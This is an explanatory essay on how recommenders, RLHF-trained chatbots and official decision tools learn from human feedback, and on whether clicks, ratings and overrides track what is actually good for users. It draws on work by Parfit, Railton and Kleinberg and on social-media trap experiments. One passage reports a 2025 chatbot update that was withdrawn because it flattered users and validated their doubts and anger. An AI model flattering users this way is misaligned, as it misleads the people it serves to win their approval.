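# Choosing the Feedback That Automated Systems Learn From, and Whether It Tracks Value to Users

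## How automated systems learn from people

Many automated systems learn from how people respond to them. Recommender systems choose which posts, songs, articles or products to show a person from a stock too large to browse. Chatbots reply to what people type. Automated decision systems make or recommend decisions about people, on matters such as credit, care or benefits. Developers of all these systems struggle to define a good output in advance, so they collect people's reactions and adjust the system to fit. A feedback signal is a recorded human reaction that developers use to train or judge a system, such as a click, a rating, a correction or a survey answer.

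Automated systems learn from people in a loop. The system shows a post, writes an answer or recommends a decision, and people react. The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the system, records some of those reactions, and a statistical model learns to predict them. The operator then changes the system to get more of the reactions that count as good, and the loop repeats.

Most reactions leave no record. A reader who found an article absorbing and one who found it dull may both close the app. Somebody also has to decide which recorded reactions count as good. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that an operator cannot avoid this decision by ruling out what is bad. For example, a rule against false news does not determine which true stories to show. Critics who object to optimizing for engagement (the actions users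 take on an item, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching) still have to name another target.

User value is how good a system's output is for the person using it. People disagree about what "good" means here, and no instrument measures it directly. Operators therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for user value. Every feedback signal is a proxy, and some are much better than others.

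### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is information that people give on purpose to express a preference, such as a star rating, a like or a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is what an operator infers from behaviour, such as clicking a link, buying a product or watching a video to the end. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes explicit feedback as clear but scarce, because most users do not take the extra step of rating things. Ordinary use produces plenty of implicit feedback, but it is hard to interpret, because a user may click by accident or buy something as a gift. Users may also ignore an item because they never saw it, so the data contain little reliable evidence of dislike.

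The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback has also become less clear. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that users now deliberately adjust behaviour that designers had treated as unguarded, to steer what a feed shows them. Someone who moves quickly past a video to see fewer like it is giving explicit feedback through an implicit channel, but the log looks the same whether or not they meant it as feedback.

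### A content feed

A large feed selects what to show in stages. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the usual sequence from company posts, academic papers and leaked documents. First, moderation filters remove forbidden items. A fast, rough model then cuts the remainder to about 500 candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, and the feed sorts them by score. A final pass adjusts the order, for instance to stop one topic or account from filling the screen.

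The learning happens mainly at the scoring stage. Models trained on past engagement predict how likely this user is to like this post, to reply to it, to share it and so on, and the developers judge those models on predictive accuracy alone. A ranking function, the formula that scores items and so decides their order, then combines the predictions. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

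Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that sets how much that reaction counts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) simulates the feed of the social network X using a formula of the same form, with likes, replies, reposts and quotes as the reactions. Real ranking functions add other terms, such as penalties for news that is probably low quality.

The probabilities come from data. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) report in *Choosing the Right Weights* that employees typically pick the weights, guided by experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. Some operators instead choose a single overriding measure, such as retention (whether users keep coming back over days, weeks or months), and let an algorithm find the weights that best serve it.

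A small example shows how much the weights can affect a feed's ranking. Suppose a feed has two posts to offer one user. For post A, the models predict a 20% chance that the user will like it and a 1% chance that the user will reply. For post B, they predict 5% and 4%. With a weight of 1 on likes, the scores depend on the reply weight as follows.

| Weight on a reply | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
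|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 | A |
| 5 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 | tie |
| 10 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 | B |

Post A leads by 0.15 on likes and trails by 0.03 on replies, so the order flips when a reply counts for 0.15 / 0.03 = 5 likes. The user's tastes, the posts and the predictions are the same in every row, so an employee can change what the user sees by editing one number. Whether the user is better off depends on whether replies to posts like B tend to be thanks or quarrels, which the formula doesn't take into account.

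An operator unsure which weight to use often runs an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in outcome is good evidence that the version caused it. The operator still has to choose which outcome to compare. If the predictions above hold, 1,000 users who see post A will produce about 200 likes and 10 replies, and 1,000 who see post B will produce about 50 likes and 40 replies. The operator will therefore keep the low reply weight if the test counts likes, but raise it if the test counts replies.

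### A chatbot

After its initial training, a language model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with scraps of web text about executive orders and calendar years. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of that further training. The standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, has three steps.

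Developers begin by training the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns the format. They then recruit people, called raters, to judge its outputs, usually under written instructions. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect comparisons because judging is easier than writing, so people can often say which of two poems they prefer even when they could have written neither. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts human judgements, and its predictions then serve as the score in training. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model, altered to output a single number for each reply.

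To turn "A is better than B" into numbers, developers mostly rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives reply A the score r<sub>A</sub> and reply B the score r<sub>B</sub>, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

With scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, that raters will choose A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because the formula uses only the difference. A reward score therefore only ranks a reply against others, and even the highest-scoring reply may not be good.

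Training fits the scores to the raters' choices by adjusting the model's parameters to lower the average penalty across comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which scores a system's actions and adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. In each round, the language model writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the language model to favour the higher-scoring ones. No person judges these replies, so the raters influence them only through the reward model, whose score Lambert describes as at best a proxy for what developers want.

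RLHF is now one of several training stages. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly, without a human rater. Even when people's judgements are used, the score rarely comes from a single source. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and states that their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. Chatbot developers therefore have to decide how much each signal should count.

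### A system that advises an official

In the third case, the system's output affects someone other than the person who responds to it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a tool for child protection workers in a Colorado county. Callers report suspected abuse or neglect to a hotline, and teams of about five workers decide which families to investigate, usually the next weekday morning. They select roughly 30% of reports for investigation. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency will remove the child to foster care within two years. The predicted risk is 48% at a score of 20, 14% at a score of 15, and less than 0.5% at a score of 1.

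The developers trained the model on about 500,000 past records from 2010 to 2014. Those records show whether officials removed a child, which doesn't establish whether anyone harmed the child. The developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own files, although officials have some discretion over it. The feedback signal therefore consists of earlier decisions by the same kind of agency and doesn't include the views of parents or children. The model also leaves out the content of the new allegation, but workers could see it and were free to ignore the model's score.

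Because of this doubt about the training signal, it matters that Grimon and Mills judged the tool on children's later hospital records, which the developers had not used. In a trial with 4,681 children, they let teams see the score for a random set of families. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among the children whose teams could see the score. This is much stronger evidence of benefit than accuracy in predicting removals would have been.

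Officials' reactions can also shape such a system. Human reviewers override a system when they replace its recommendation with another decision, and a log of these overrides is a feedback signal. For *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the scoring rules of a tool that US immigration authorities have used since 2012 to recommend whom to detain. Supervisors could override the tool, and officials repeatedly revised its rules to make overrides less frequent. In January 2014, for example, they lowered the threshold for a high public-safety risk from 12 points to 9, which made a recommendation to detain more likely for people with criminal records. The same revision increased recommendations to release people with community ties and no criminal record.

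Evans and Koulish interpret the falling override rate as a sign that customary detention practice reshaped the tool, which was supposed to constrain that practice. A falling rate can also look like improvement. The log could not be used to choose between these interpretations, because it recorded only that a supervisor disagreed with the tool, not which of them was right.

### The choices people make

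Software performs most of the steps in all three loops, but people make at least five kinds of choice that the data do not determine: what to record, whom to ask, what to ask, how to weight the answers, and when to overrule the result.

The feedback a system records depends on design as well as storage. Thorburn and colleagues note that if a platform enlarges its like button, more people press it, and each like becomes weaker evidence of how much the user valued the post. In child protection, choosing removal from the home as the outcome, rather than, say, hospital admission, determined what "risk" meant before training began.

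An automated system may learn from the reactions of all users, the minority who press feedback buttons, hired raters or officials. Its designers' own views also influence what it learns. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) examined how large recommenders had changed in response to problems such as clickbait. Designers noticed a problem, had people label examples of it, trained a classifier on the labels and adjusted the ranking. The paper identifies the first step as the weak point because it favours problems that affect designers and their social circles, as well as the designers' moral views.

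The way raters are asked for feedback affects the answers they give. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the book, compares a five-point scale that allows ties with an eight-point scale that doesn't. When two replies are equally good, raters can call a tie on the first scale but have to choose one on the second. Raters can also score each reply alone, mark single passages or write a critique, though most developers reduce all of this feedback to a winner and a loser.

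There is some theory on how to weight different behaviours. Milli and colleagues call a behaviour value-faithful if users do it more on items they would value on reflection than on items they would not. In their model, as long as producers do not adapt their posts to the formula, the best weights for the user are proportional to value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the prediction. A signal twice as faithful as another but with four times the variance should get half the weight, so a rare, honest rating can deserve less weight than its faithfulness alone would suggest. Producers do adapt, and the model also accounts for how hard a signal is to manipulate. The rule is difficult to use in practice because an operator must already know how faithful each behaviour is, which takes some evidence of value from outside the behaviours themselves.

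Operators find overruling the metrics the hardest choice to defend, because it means trusting judgement over numbers. In April 2025, a ChatGPT update from OpenAI did well in automated evaluations and a small A/B test, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update, then began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company called the release the wrong decision and has since committed to blocking launches over such qualitative warnings, even when A/B results look good.

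### Human oversight

Writers often use "human oversight" to mean something narrower than these choices. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) covers only oversight of a running system, in which a person monitors the system, spots failures and steps in, for instance by overwriting a decision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define intervention to include retraining and redesigning a system, and they distinguish three layers of it. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report intervenes in real time. A designer who watches for declining accuracy across many reports and retrains the model exercises systemic oversight. A compliance officer who orders retraining in response to patient reports enforces legal and contractual duties. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) also extends oversight to the conditions under which systems evolve.

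The wider sense of human oversight, which includes responsibility for the five choices as well as checking single outputs, is the useful one for systems that learn from feedback. A moderator who inspects individual posts may find nothing wrong with them, and could not tell from the posts alone that somebody had raised the reply weight from 1 to 10. A supervisor who reviews one detention case sees a risk level, but could easily miss that the threshold behind it had moved.

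Defining oversight this broadly spreads the duty over designers, managers, raters and reviewers, so it can end up belonging to nobody. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight be explicitly assigned, and that overseers both understand when to act and have the power to do so. They warn that poor arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. A reviewer who can reject individual recommendations but has no say over the training signal or the thresholds is in roughly that position.

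## What it means for something to be valuable to a user

Anyone who calls a click or a rating a poor proxy for user value needs some idea of what user value is. Philosophers have long argued over a broader version of this question. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorts their answers into three kinds. Hedonistic theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is the one that best fulfils their desires. Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

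### Five accounts

Designers can learn about a person's desires in several ways and get different answers, so they need finer distinctions. Five accounts cover most of what people mean by user value, and each requires different measurements.

| Account | Output A is better for a user than output B if… | What one would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | the user picks A when both are available | Clicks, viewing time, purchases, the payment a user demands to give A up |
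| Stated preference | the user says, when asked, that they want A rather than B | Survey answers, written instructions, settings |
| Satisfaction | the user reports being more satisfied with A than with B | Ratings after use, questionnaires on mood or life satisfaction |
| Reflective preference | the user would endorse A over B after informed thought | Choices made with the relevant facts and time to think, later endorsement |
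| Objective good | A does more for the things that make a life go well, whether or not the user wants them | Learning, health, friendships, accuracy of beliefs |

In economics, a revealed preference is one inferred from what a person does. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe how heavily machine learning relies on this idea. They also distinguish three meanings of "preference": a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, and an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. A click is direct evidence only of a disposition to choose.

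Reported satisfaction resembles hedonism, but users' answers depend on the survey question and its timing. A user can rate a single chatbot reply or how much they agree with a statement such as "The conditions of my life are excellent", and the two ratings may move in opposite directions. Stray and colleagues find little consensus on how to define well-being, and they regard improving it over months or years as a major open problem for recommender systems.

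Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives a precise version of the reflective account. A+ is an idealized version of a person, A, who knows all the facts about A's body, mind and circumstances, imagines every option vividly and makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to seek it, supposing that A+ were to take A's place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what A+ would want for A, rather than for himself, because A may need information that A+ already has.

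Designers can't ask A+ directly, so they have to approximate A+'s answers. One way is to give people the relevant facts and some time to think before asking them. Another is to check later whether they still stand by what they chose.

Parfit's examples of good things under the objective account include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty, and his bad things include deception and manipulation. To use this account in practice, somebody has to write the list. Stray and colleagues merged four earlier compilations, one of them from a large BBC study of users, and added items from several ethical traditions. About 40 people from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association of companies, universities and civil society groups, then rated and discussed the combined list. Stray and colleagues don't present it as universal, and such a panel knows more about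 recommenders than about the lives of the people who use them.

### A student who wants the answer

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to solve tonight's homework problem. She enrolled in the course to learn the subject, but she also wants to go to bed. If the chatbot lets her choose between a hint and a full solution, she takes the solution, so the solution is better for her on the choice account. Her stated preference depends on what she is asked and when. Tonight she would say she wants the answer, but if asked in the first week what she wanted from the course, she would have said she wanted to understand the subject. Her satisfaction would probably be high tonight and lower during the exam.

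Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) included in *Free Will*, offers a way to describe the student's conflict. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If some other desire moves him, he still does something he wants to do, but he doesn't have the will he wants. The student may similarly want both to get the answer and to learn, and want her desire to learn to be the one she acts on.

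If so, the hint is more valuable to her on the reflective account. But a designer can't tell from the request alone whether she is like this. She may have already mastered the material and see the exercise as busywork, in which case she could endorse the shortcut however long she thought about it. Or she may need the credit and have no interest in the subject, even with full information. In that last case the reflective and objective accounts differ, because an objective list theorist can still hold that learning would be good for her.

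Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers build AI assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant, rather than to satisfy preferences as such. They think a good assistant understands that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests. This fits the student who wants to learn, but an assistant would still need to distinguish her from the student with busywork, and the obvious way to do that is to ask her.

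### Reassurance about a false belief

A man believes a herbal supplement has cured his high blood pressure and asks a chatbot to confirm that he can stop worrying. He wants reassurance, says so, and will rate a reassuring reply highly, so the first three accounts seem to favour reassuring him. But his stated preferences are more complicated, because he might well say no if asked whether he wanted a chatbot to comfort him with falsehoods about his health.

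In this example the false belief could make him ill, and even a hedonist would object to that. Parfit gives a case that isolates the falsehood itself. Suppose a man strongly wants not to be deceived, but other people deceive him and he never finds out. The theory Parfit calls Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about features of our lives that we can detect by introspection, so it implies that the deception did not make his life worse. The Success Theory counts all of a person's preferences about their own life, so it implies that the deception did make his life worse. A satisfaction survey cannot settle the disagreement, because he would give the same answers whether or not he had been deceived.

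On the reflective account, it is better for the man to hear that the supplement doesn't work, because his informed self knows this and would want him to hear it. But honesty is not always better for the person on this account. Suppose a dying woman wrongly believes that her estranged son has forgiven her, and she has no way left to reach him. Her informed self might prefer that she keep the belief. An objective list that includes knowledge gives some reason to tell her the truth, though other items on the list may weigh against it.

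### An evening of videos

Someone opens a video app meaning to stay for ten minutes, watches for three hours, enjoys most of it, and regrets it the next morning. The log records that they repeatedly chose to watch another video, though their stated plan was to stop after ten minutes. Their satisfaction was high that evening and low the next morning, so anyone who judges value by satisfaction has to say which report counts.

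The viewer's regret does not by itself show that the videos were the worse choice, because the viewer might have regretted a dutiful early night even more. Parfit discusses a similar problem, using a choice between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. Suppose that he would never regret either choice. If the absence of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, then each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He instead compares how strongly he would have favoured each option if he had taken it. An operator cannot make that comparison for the videos, because it can ask the viewer only about the evening that took place.

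Another of Parfit's examples bears on how operators add up engagement. He imagines giving someone an addictive drug, so that the person wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection and satisfies it at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, and supplies never run out. On a theory that adds up fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, the addiction benefits the person because it adds a strong, fulfilled desire every day for life. Parfit finds this implausible. He prefers theories that count only global preferences, which are about a whole part of one's life or all of it, and the addict would globally prefer not to be addicted.

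The total number of videos watched is the kind of sum that Parfit rejects. The two cases differ, though, because the viewer enjoyed the videos, while Parfit's addict gets no pleasure from the drug. Enjoyment has some value on nearly any account, so the evening may have been valuable even if a shorter one would have been better. Some researchers model such cases as a conflict between impulsive and deliberate choice.

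### A product people use only because others do

In the three cases so far, a wiser or better-informed user could simply choose differently. Some products harm even users who know exactly what they are doing. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, define a trap of this kind. Let u(1, X) be a person's utility from using a free product when a fraction X of other people use it, and u(0, X) the utility from not using it. The person is in a trap if both of these hold:

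u(1, X) > u(0, X)  and  u(1, X) < u(0, 0)

Given what everyone else does, the person is better off using the product. The person would be better off still if nobody used it.

To find out whether social media works like this, the researchers asked US college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students knew that the researchers would draw a random offer and make it only to those whose earlier answers implied that they would accept. Exaggerating could therefore hurt a student, since someone who would leave for $50 but demanded $80 would miss an offer of $60.

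The students valued access under three conditions. In the first, everyone else stayed on the app. In the second, the researchers would also ask all the other participating students at the university to leave. In the third, all participants, including the student, would leave together, and the student said whether they would pay for this or need payment to accept it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports these averages for current users. A minus sign means that they would pay to have the app switched off.

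| Value of four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| All participants leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The first and third rows give the cost of being left out. If using TikTok among other users is worth −$24 compared with a campus that has no TikTok, and $55 more than going without it while others use it, then going without it while others use it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. The average user stays on the app because leaving alone would increase their loss from $24 to $79.

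About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus. Among users who wished the app gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, where being left out should matter much less. The collective valuation of map apps stayed positive, and only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without them. A general dislike of technology or an oddity of the questions is therefore unlikely to explain the TikTok and Instagram results.

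The evidence comes from college students, who are heavy users and often have friends on the same campus, so it may not apply to other users. According to the 2023 paper, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to give the account name that participation required. Some refused because they didn't want to miss out, so the sample may lack the most attached users. The collective deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%. But those who thought it more likely gave more negative values, which suggests that doubt weakened the result rather than producing it. The case for a trap is strong for TikTok on these campuses but weaker for Instagram, where the average loss is small and just under half of users reported one.

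All five accounts have trouble with this case. Students choose to stay on the apps when they can only leave alone, but choose to leave when they can all leave together. The market offers them only the first option, so their everyday behaviour doesn't show what they would choose if they had the second. Stated preferences don't match the payments either. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% valued its presence negatively. For Instagram, 57% said they would prefer a world without it, while 46% valued its presence negatively. These gaps may arise partly because a world without an app differs from a campus without it for four weeks.

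A user could be very satisfied with a session on the app because it relieves the worry about missing out. Comparing users with non-users would not reveal the problem, since both groups live among people who use the app, and an ordinary A/B test has the same limitation. On reflection, a user might prefer to stay if others stay and to leave if others leave. Judged by an objective list of goods that includes friendship, the app has mixed effects, because it helps people keep up with friends but also makes it harder to do so without the app.

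How much people value a product can also depend on whether others still have access to its rivals. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a proposed US ban of TikTok. People valued other social apps substantially more if everyone lost TikTok than if only one user did.

### The paternalism objection

If people's choices can be such poor guides to what is good for them, designers may feel entitled to discount those choices. Many people object that this would be worse than the original problem.

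1. What is good for users sometimes differs from what they choose.
2. When it does, designers who want to serve users must rely on their own estimate of what is good for them.
3. Designers know little about any one user's life, and their employers profit more from some estimates than from others.
4. Designers can put any disagreement from a user down to ignorance, habit or weak will, so nothing a user chooses can count against the estimate.
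5. Discounting choice therefore gives designers power over users without any limit, and they should give people what they choose.

The hard cases support the first premise, and the third is plainly true of most large platforms. A common objection to the conclusion is that designers already take a position when they choose a metric. They must decide whether a like, a reply or a return visit counts as the user's choice, and how much weight to give each. This objection works against the claim that maximizing clicks is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular intervention. Designers who can't be neutral can still leave users more or less room to choose for themselves.

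The fourth premise is the weakest, at least against the reflective account. On Railton's view, what is good for users depends on what they would want if they knew more. A designer who thinks the student would rather have a hint is making a prediction about her, and can test it by explaining the trade-off and letting her decide. If she still wants the answer, that is evidence that the designer was wrong. Railton also warns against wishful thinking about people's real interests. To flourish, some people may need things that others find philistine or unappetizing, so a designer cannot assume that an informed user would share the designer's tastes.

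This test is imperfect because, as Railton acknowledges, giving people information can change what they want as well as reveal it. Watson raises a deeper problem for appeals to higher-order desires. He argues that they are just more desires, with no special authority unless the person also identifies with them. Indoctrination can also produce higher-order desires, and perhaps long exposure to a system that alters its users' preferences can too.

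The objection is strongest against the objective account, on which something can be good for a user who would never want it. Parfit describes a compromise that would limit what a designer could justify imposing on users for their own good. Perhaps knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty are good for people only when they strongly want them, and enjoyment is good only when they enjoy the right things. On that view, forcing a lesson on a student who doesn't want to learn gives her little or nothing of value.

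Another reply is that what is good for someone is a separate question from what a designer may do about it. A designer might be right that a third hour of videos is bad for a viewer and still have no right to cut it off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this restraint to assistants. In their view, a good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what a person wants, and when a choice is hard because the options are good in ways that can't easily be compared, it helps the person choose well without claiming to know which is best. A designer who agreed could ask the student at the start of term whether she wants hints or answers, and let the viewer set a stopping time. These settings have to change what the system does, however. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that placebo controls, which change nothing, can still raise satisfaction.

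Informing users and asking them what they want may not always be enough. Stray and colleagues consider a recommender that could infer that a user has an eating disorder. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to override the user's expressed wish to see dieting videos if research indicates that these lead to bad outcomes for such people. They leave the question open. A sensible limit would require stronger evidence of serious harm the more firmly a system resists a user's request. Here the harm may be grave, but the system has only inferred the illness, which the user never disclosed, and the inference may be wrong. Recommending fewer dieting videos unprompted would be easier to defend than blocking them when the user searches for them.

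### Value to other people

The paternalism objection concerns what designers do for a user's own sake. Restricting something because it harms other people needs a different justification. Railton would rather call cruel desires morally bad than insist that satisfying them could never be good for the person who has them. By the same reasoning, a chatbot developer can refuse to help a user harass a neighbour without claiming that the refusal benefits the user.

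Asking people what they want can blur this distinction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate welfare preferences, which concern only one's own good, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns. They imagine that most users, when asked, say they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up these answers may be a fair guide to the users' immediate welfare, but it leaves out the copyright holders, who the paper suggests might deserve a veto.

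Even when users care about others, a benefit to others is not necessarily a benefit to the user. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal illness, and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it, and he finds it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better. Similarly, a recommender that fulfilled its users' wishes for strangers could do a great deal of good, though little of that good would be value to the users themselves.

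A system can affect people who never use it, and a survey of users would miss them. Stray and colleagues count content producers and non-users among a recommender's stakeholders, and give the example of recommendations that send crowds to a formerly obscure place. In the social media experiment, 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would have paid something to have it switched off on campus. For Instagram, the share was 56%, but that figure is uncertain because the 2023 paper had only 25 non-users of Instagram in its main sample.

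In automated decisions about people, the people affected matter more than the user. The user of the child protection tool in Colorado is the worker who reads the score, and that worker could choose a tool, rate it highly and approve of it on reflection even if it did not help children.

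## What behaviour does and does not reveal about value

Operators find the choice account of user value the easiest to apply because they already log what people do.

1. People choose what they value.
2. The log captures those choices.
3. A system that learns to predict people's choices, and shows them what they are most likely to choose, therefore gives them what they value.

Behaviour has the advantage as evidence of being cheap to collect, and surveys yield orders of magnitude less data, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Some behaviour is also hard to fake. Claiming in a survey to love long documentaries takes no effort, but watching one takes two hours. Signals that require little effort are easier to fake, since a like takes a fraction of a second and bot accounts can supply likes in bulk. Economists have traditionally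 trusted choices over survey answers because answers may not predict what people do, and people may shape them to suit the researcher, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

People often choose what they value, but there are familiar exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest hopes the host will move the bowl out of reach, but the host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Eating salad is better evidence of what the guest wants than eating chips is, so the host can't correct for the problem by discounting everything the guest eats by the same amount.

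The log also records choices incompletely, since thanks and quarrels may both be counted simply as replies. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) adds that people tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when a lower result would serve them better. It also points out that people explore new things less than they should, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. A system that learns from those choices will keep offering them familiar things.

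Better prediction doesn't solve these problems. A system that could predict exactly when the guest would take another chip would be ideal for keeping the guest eating, and it would pass any test of predictive accuracy.

### Impulse and judgement

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the chip example into a mathematical model of a feed. They assume that the operator wants only to make users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed. The user can decide by impulse (system 1), which responds only to the item on the screen, or by judgement (system 2), which looks ahead and weighs the rest of the session against other uses of the time. They measure the user's welfare by judgement alone.

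With probability p, an item appeals to the user's impulses, and the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the user makes a considered decision about whether to stay. The probability p is called the "moreishness" of the content.

In a simplified case, every item is worth 1 less to the user than whatever else they could be doing, for a net value of −1. Judgement would leave at the first opportunity, so the session lasts only while impulse continues it. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability p, a third with probability p<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected number of items is

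1 + p + p<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − p)

If p is 0.5, the user sees 2 items on average and loses 2 units of welfare. If a redesign raises p to 0.9, the user sees 10 items and loses 10. An A/B test that compares the two versions by items viewed will show the redesign as a fivefold improvement.

In the full model, far-sighted users who expect a visit to leave them worse off never open the app. The simplified case therefore fits people who didn't decide to start, such as someone who comes across a platform's video embedded on another site. It also fits people who misjudge how long they will stay.

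In the full model, the content is worth something to the user at first. Each item has an average value v, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the user still wants more. The part of the session that the user wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. After that, the user gains nothing further, but impulse may keep the session going. This unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average and costs W per item. It can have a length of zero, because the last wanted item may not trigger impulse at all. The expected totals are

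items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, and that an operator tries three changes to its feed.

| Version of the feed | q | p | Items viewed | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

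The first two changes both lengthen the session from 6 items to 9, so a test that counts items would rate them equally, even though one raises the value of the visit by 3 units and the other lowers it by 3. In the last row, a visit would run to 14 items and leave the user 4 units worse off, so the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where the visit is worth nothing to the user. In this example, that happens when p is about 0.83 and the session lasts 10 items. An operator who kept raising p would see engagement grow steadily until the user suddenly left.

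In the model, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If moreish content is also more valuable, some increase in p leaves the user better off. Engagement can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse, for example if a feed offers a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have taught the same thing.

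An operator can learn more by looking at several kinds of behaviour together. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become more moreish, since the people with the best alternatives leave first. If many users leave as soon as a break is suggested, they were probably staying on impulse. Retention is therefore more informative than session length, but it can mislead too: many students in the TikTok experiment kept using the app even though they would have paid to have it switched off for everyone.

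The model treats the user's judgement as their real interest, an assumption that philosophers dispute. Someone who thinks people plan too little fun into their evenings could argue that a few of the unwanted items did the user good. The model also assumes that a user's tastes stay fixed, so it leaves out habit.

### Limits that people set for themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured both self-control and habit in an experiment on about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each of these. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override it immediately. This let people decide on their limits in advance rather than while scrolling.

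Nobody paid participants to limit their app use, but 78% of those who could set limits chose ones that restricted their use, and kept them through the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits, which is hard to explain if they wanted every minute they spent on the apps.

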